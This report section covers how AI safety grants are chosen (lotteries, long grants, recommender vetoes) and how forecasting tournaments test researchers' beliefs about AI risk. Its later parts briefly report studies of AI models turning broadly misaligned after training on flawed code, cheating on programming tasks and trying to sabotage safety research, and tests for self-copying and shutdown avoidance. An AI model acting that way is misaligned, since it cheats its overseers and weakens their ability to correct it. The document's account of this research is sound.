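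Applications to a British Academy grant scheme rose by about 70% after the academy began using a lottery. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowships to separate the lottery's effect from general trends. They found about 500 additional applicants a year, and the number of Asian and British Asian applicants rose disproportionately. (Emond works for the academy.) The larger pool may bring in more varied ideas, but the study didn't measure that. The academy extended the lottery to 2028 partly because it doesn't yet know how the funded research will turn out.

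A simple lottery can also produce bad choices. If the threshold is 5, a proposal that every reviewer scored 6 can beat one they all scored 9. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this criticism of the method most funders use. A funder can avoid the problem by paying for the clear winners and drawing lots only among proposals whose order is uncertain.

A lottery would help the extortion study by giving it the same chance as the deception test if the threshold were an average score of 5.5, but not if three reviewers who disliked a proposal could exclude it. None of the documented grants for the hypotheses in this report came from a lottery.

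### Longer grants and neglected approaches

A funder can also change how it treats researchers after choosing them. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who mostly relied on shorter government grants with stricter reviews. The institute funds researchers for several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and about twice as many that ranked in the top 1% by citations, but they also produced more flops.

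The institute chose its scientists, so some of the difference may reflect talent that the comparison missed. Still, the result suggests that people with unusual ideas need time as well as permission to pursue them. In AI safety, long grants go to established organisations. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, while Long's first grant covered five weeks.

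Some programmes deliberately look for neglected work. AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, pursues alignment ideas that few others are working on. One is to train a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope of making deception less likely. But this is an unusual method for addressing a risk that the field already takes very seriously, and a programme that looks for neglected methods can easily miss neglected risks. Google DeepMind's funding call for multi-agent research is closer to what is needed, because it specifies the risk and lets applicants choose the method.

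### How far the evidence carries over

The finding that luck matters near the funding cut-off probably applies to AI safety. Experts in the field disagree about which dangers are real as well as about the quality of the work, so different reviewers could easily fund different projects.

Wang's result is harder to apply to AI safety. Reviewers of a conference paper judge finished work by largely shared standards, and much of their disagreement may be noise. Someone who agrees with Byrnes that superintelligence will come from a brain-like algorithm can explain why they disagree with most reviewers. Minority support might therefore be more informative in AI safety than it was at the conference. Nobody has tested this, and doing so would be hard because citations are a poor measure of whether research made AI safer.

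Funding more of the runners-up is the simplest alternative to a clever rule, and it did best in Wang's test. Growing budgets have made this more realistic. But funding more proposals with good average scores still leaves out ideas that most reviewers reject. A funder that wants to cover neglected risks should therefore reserve some of its budget for individual judgement, though the evidence doesn't show how much.

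### What it costs

Letting individuals decide makes it more likely that somebody funds a bad project. Suppose each of 12 recommenders has a 5% chance of badly overrating a particular proposal, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. If the project is useless, the funder only loses some money, but one person's mistake could also fund a harmful project, such as one that publishes a working method for hiding loyalties in AI models. A sensible rule would let individuals fund work that others think is pointless, but let those others block work they can show is dangerous.

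The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publicly disown a grant but not block it. In 2025, two or more of them disowned a $667,000 recommendation for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, but the recommendation stayed on the list.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell why a project got money. The fund publishes how much each panel recommended, but not its reasons, and three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 were anonymous. The podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* includes a complaint that nobody at Coefficient Giving now blogs about their thinking as its co-founder Holden Karnofsky once did. As Coefficient Giving makes faster decisions with fewer approvals, researchers it rejects are less likely to learn which of their assumptions it doubts.

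None of these methods corrects the donor's own blind spots. Tallinn sets his fund's priorities, decides how far to trust each recommender and can adjust the final amounts. Mowshowitz expects a lot of new money from people who sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and worries that by default much of it will go to safe, easily explained choices.

Some donors may also have reasons not to look closely at certain risks. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people as its priorities for AI resilience. The list omits power grabs, which leaders of AI companies are considered among the most likely to attempt. The omission may be innocent, but researchers who study such power grabs would be wise to find donors with no stake in an AI company.

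Funders could ask grantmakers to write down, before making a grant, what they expect it to achieve and how likely they think that is. This would make each grantmaker's judgement easier to check. After a few years, donors would have some evidence about which grantmakers deserve a larger budget for unusual grants.

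## Forecasts as a test of what researchers believe

A grantmaker's written expectations are evidence only if someone later checks them and counts the misses as carefully as the hits. The same is true of the expectations of researchers who disagree about whether the field is ignoring a danger. If one side understands AI better, it should be better at predicting some of what happens next.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has tried this on a large scale. Its forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. So far, their accuracy on short-term questions gives almost no indication of whose estimates of existential risk to trust.

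### Turning a hypothesis into a question

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test with forecasts because the harm might take decades. But researchers could test one of its premises sooner by checking whether councils in towns that depend economically on data centres start to pay less attention to residents than councils in similar towns that don't.

"Less attention" is too vague to settle. A better measure might be how often a council turns down a building project that at least 50 residents have formally opposed. Counting repaired roads wouldn't work, since a town with data-centre money can repair more of them while ignoring what people want. The question could then be whether, between 2027 and the end of 2030, the rejection rate will fall by at least 10 percentage points more in 20 towns that get a third of their revenue from data centres than in 20 similar towns that don't. A research group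 that neither side employs would publish both lists of towns in advance, take the numbers from council minutes, and cancel the question if more than five towns stopped publishing their minutes.

Supporters and sceptics of the hypothesis then write down their probabilities. Suppose a supporter says 40% and the consensus among other researchers is 5%. The question is useful because they disagree. If everyone said 20%, the answer wouldn't show whose judgement was better. At the end of 2030 the research group settles the question and scores the forecasts. After many questions, a funder could let the people with the best records direct more of its money, or spend more on the hypotheses whose supporters had predicted well.

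Good questions of this kind are hard to write, but the assumptions researchers list when they red-team an agenda would be a natural starting point.

### Scoring the answers

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

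| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Dissenter, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The consensus does much worse if the event happens and slightly better if it doesn't. Now suppose there are many events of this kind and a fraction *f* of them happen. A forecaster who gives each one a probability *p* gets an average score of:

*f*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*)*p*² = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

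The last term is the same for everyone, so the forecaster whose *p* is closer to *f* gets the better score. The consensus and the dissenter tie if 22.5% of the events happen, which is halfway between their forecasts of 5% and 40%.

The formula also shows that the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that people get the best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 40% expects a score of 0.24 for saying so, about 0.36 for repeating the consensus, and 0.49 for exaggerating to 90%.

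A single event is weak evidence of which side is right. Even if the dissenter's 40% is correct, there is a 60% chance that the event won't happen and the consensus will get the better score. The table below shows how often the wrong side scores better.

| Number of independent questions | Dissenter wins although 5% is right | Consensus wins although 40% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 2% | 34% |
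| 20 | 0.3% | 5% |

A success can still be good evidence if a funder was already following that dissenter. If the funder had thought there was a 10% chance that the dissenter's forecast of 40% was right and a 90% chance that the consensus forecast of 5% was, seeing the event happen should raise the 10% to 47%. But people usually hear about a dissenter after the success. If 20 dissenters each bet on a different event, and the consensus is right that each event has a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one dissenter's event will happen. Funders therefore need to choose whose forecasts to follow before the results come in.

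### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters taking part. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, where most questions had answers within two years. The participants debated in writing and could earn money for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy.

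The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

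The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback. Another had wanted to call people to discuss their disagreements, but had to use comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

There are also reasons to be careful with the percentages. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has worried about AI for years, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may reflect the experts' ties to it rather than their knowledge. In the institute's separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered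 in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, which seems likely. But even a much smaller effect could be larger than the difference between 1% and 6%.

### How the first forecasts turned out

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

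| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

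Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts in both fields seem to have expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Their better AI forecasts therefore don't necessarily show that they understand technology better.

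Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but not two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot.

The institute also checked whether the people with the best short-term scores had particular views about extinction, and found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and long-term estimates were all close to zero. This result gives little support for using a tournament to decide which risks deserve more money, although 38 questions are a small sample and only some were about AI. The answers to the next large group of questions will be known in 2030.

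### Looking for a question that would change minds

After the tournament, the institute tried to find out what would bring the two sides together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could settle the matter. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff suggested some of the concerned participants.

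For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, talked and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with the drop in the concerned group. Of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

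One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The small effect is less surprising than it looks, because people should expect the answer to a question to narrow their disagreement only if they predict different answers. Suppose a worried researcher puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it near zero. The researcher would move to 30% if a test found a dangerous ability and to 10% if it didn't. If both think the two results are equally likely, they should both expect the researcher's estimate to stay at 20% on average. If the sceptic thinks there is only a 10% chance of finding the ability, he or she should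 expect the researcher's estimate to fall to 12% on average. But in the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-term indicators.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause extinction, population collapse or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic who expects the change in 2450 can agree that gradual disempowerment is a real danger and still see no reason to fund work on it now.

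As evidence, the sceptics cared most about demonstrations of harmful AI behaviour and new lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. An experiment may therefore do more than a longer argument to convince sceptics that a risk is neglected.

### The expert panel's latest forecasts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered major risks. The experts gave a 0.3% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These probabilities are far below the Delphi panel's, but they mostly refer to a much larger disaster, one that kills about a tenth of humanity. Both experts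 and superforecasters thought that a less extreme kind of major harm driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that many panellists expect more from AI than they did in the first survey. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters had mostly favoured "technology of the decade" at first, and they also shifted towards expecting more.

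*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd, a member of the forecasting panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

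Mathematics produced the largest misses. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to solve it, by 2040. Todd reports that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. The 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but anyone who had planned for a solution in 2040 would have been wrong by more than a decade. This kind of error can be detected only if forecasters give probabilities for several dates.

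Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* offers two explanations for the misses. The first is that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may work badly for AI. People who reasoned from one big idea, that more computing power brings more ability, did better. The second is that the forecasters may have been unlucky once. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so wrong forecasts on ten benchmarks may amount to a single surprise about the speed of progress. If so, the ten misses are closer to the first row of the earlier table than to the last.

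People who expected rapid progress deserve some credit. Their success supports hypotheses that depend on very capable AI arriving soon, such as Davidson's about coups, but it doesn't support all of the other premises in those hypotheses. For example, someone can correctly predict an AI's mathematics score and still be wrong about whether soldiers would notice a secret loyalty built into their AI equipment.

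### What nobody can score

A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen. A forecaster who puts the chance at zero will therefore never get a bad score for it, while one who honestly says 5% will score slightly worse whenever anyone can check. So even a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for understating the risk of extinction.

Conditional forecasts create a similar difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts in the panel's tenth survey expected 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. At most one of those scenarios will happen, so at least one of the forecasts can never be tested. Claims about neglected risks are often conditional too, because they concern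 what would happen if nobody did more work.

One proposed remedy is to score people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. In the 2022 tournament, participants also predicted one another's forecasts, and the institute paid bonuses to those who did this well and gave persuasive reasons. It wants to find out whether people with this skill are also more accurate over longer periods. The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk.

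That is weak evidence that the risks are low. A dissenter can predict other people's answers well, for instance by saying that most will answer 5% while personally believing 40%. But somebody with typical views can score well by assuming that everyone else thinks the same way. The method measures how well people understand opinion among forecasters, and forecasters may be wrong about a neglected risk.

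Questions about opinion can also confuse the people who report the answers. The panel had to predict what share of its members would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress. A member who was certain of slow progress but expected 30% of the panel to disagree should have entered a total of 30% for the other two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected.

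### Forecasts made by AI

AI models make it much easier to ask many forecasting questions. One model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, and in September the institute began regularly publishing four leading models' forecasts of catastrophic risks. The median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 and a 6% chance by 2050. The 2050 figure is three times the expert panel's, but the individual models' forecasts for that year ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

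AI forecasters could eventually help choose grants by estimating how much a project would reduce a risk. Astral Codex Ten explains why it is too early to rely on them for this. Their record comes from ordinary short-term questions, and AI did significantly worse when an institute tested it on conditional questions about a year earlier. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Telling one to assume rapid progress doesn't fix this, because it just raises all its estimates without working out what would follow.

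The institute is now testing AI forecasters on a computer strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do in the real world. A model that does badly in these tests would be a poor guide to which project to fund, though one that does well might still make poor forecasts about AI policy.

### A result that hardly anyone expected

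In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had trained a language model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The users in the examples hadn't asked for flaws, and the replies didn't mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It gave bored users dangerous suggestions and proposed leading Nazis as dinner guests. The effect disappeared when the training code was secure, and mostly disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

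The researchers described the experiment to other people, without revealing that the result was surprising, and asked them to predict it. Owain Evans, who led the work, says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the respondents did not expect the result. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes a pre-registered survey of experts, meaning that the researchers committed to their plan beforehand. It treats the experts' failure to predict the result as a sign of how poorly people understand what models learn from training.

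The effect also mattered outside the laboratory setting that Betley's team used. Evans describes later work at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during fairly realistic training, and became more broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage safety research.

Evans calls the survey "little", and it covered one result, which the team chose because it was surprising. Asking only about the most surprising findings could make researchers in any field look ignorant. Measuring how well researchers understand AI would require their predictions for a whole series of experiments, including those with unsurprising or null results.

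Still, this is a useful way to test forecasters. Betley's team already had the answer, so nobody had to wait until 2030 to score the predictions. AI companies and universities have many unpublished results and could ask for predictions before releasing them. For example, supporters and critics of the idea that gloomy text makes AI misbehave could predict the results of a larger training experiment and learn within months whose predictions were more accurate.

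The survey was possible only because the team had already found the effect, which they did by accident. Evans told Filan (2025) that they had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. The model trained on flawed code rated itself as poorly aligned, so Betley began asking it unrelated questions to check whether the rating was accurate. Evans knows of no theory that had predicted the answers. Filan said he wouldn't have thought to test for this. A 2024 forecasting tournament could have included hundreds of questions about AI safety without one about this effect.

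### Who writes the questions

People who choose their own questions can build an impressive record by predicting only near-certainties, which earns an excellent Brier score. Scores are therefore comparable only when everyone answers the same questions. A subtler trick is to predict something that both supporters and critics of a hypothesis expect. If a believer in gradual disempowerment correctly predicts that AI companies will grow, that is no evidence for the hypothesis, because Davidson would have predicted it too.

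One defence is to have each side write half the questions and answer all of them. A moderator could then drop any question on which the two sides give nearly the same probability. Some sceptics may refuse to spend time on a hypothesis they consider silly, so a funder would probably have to pay them.

Open calls for questions bring in people the organisers wouldn't have thought to ask. Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to suggest better cruxes, and provide calculators that estimate how much the answer to a question would change someone's mind or narrow a disagreement, so proposers have a score to beat. However, the calculators need probabilities from people who already have views on the subject. A question about a danger that nobody has considered might get a low rating because nobody yet sees why the answer would matter.

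Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can write questions about the future as well as answer them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A model could generate thousands of questions about how a new kind of training might go wrong, and researchers could test the ones forecasters disagree on most. But if the model learned from the same papers as the researchers, many of its questions will have the same gaps.

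The expert panel already has the participants and scoring that such questions need. The institute could reserve a few places in each survey for questions from people with unpopular hypotheses, and pick some of them by lottery so that its staff don't have to find the idea plausible first. Even if the author's prediction turned out to be wrong, the survey would record how likely other experts had thought it was, and why.
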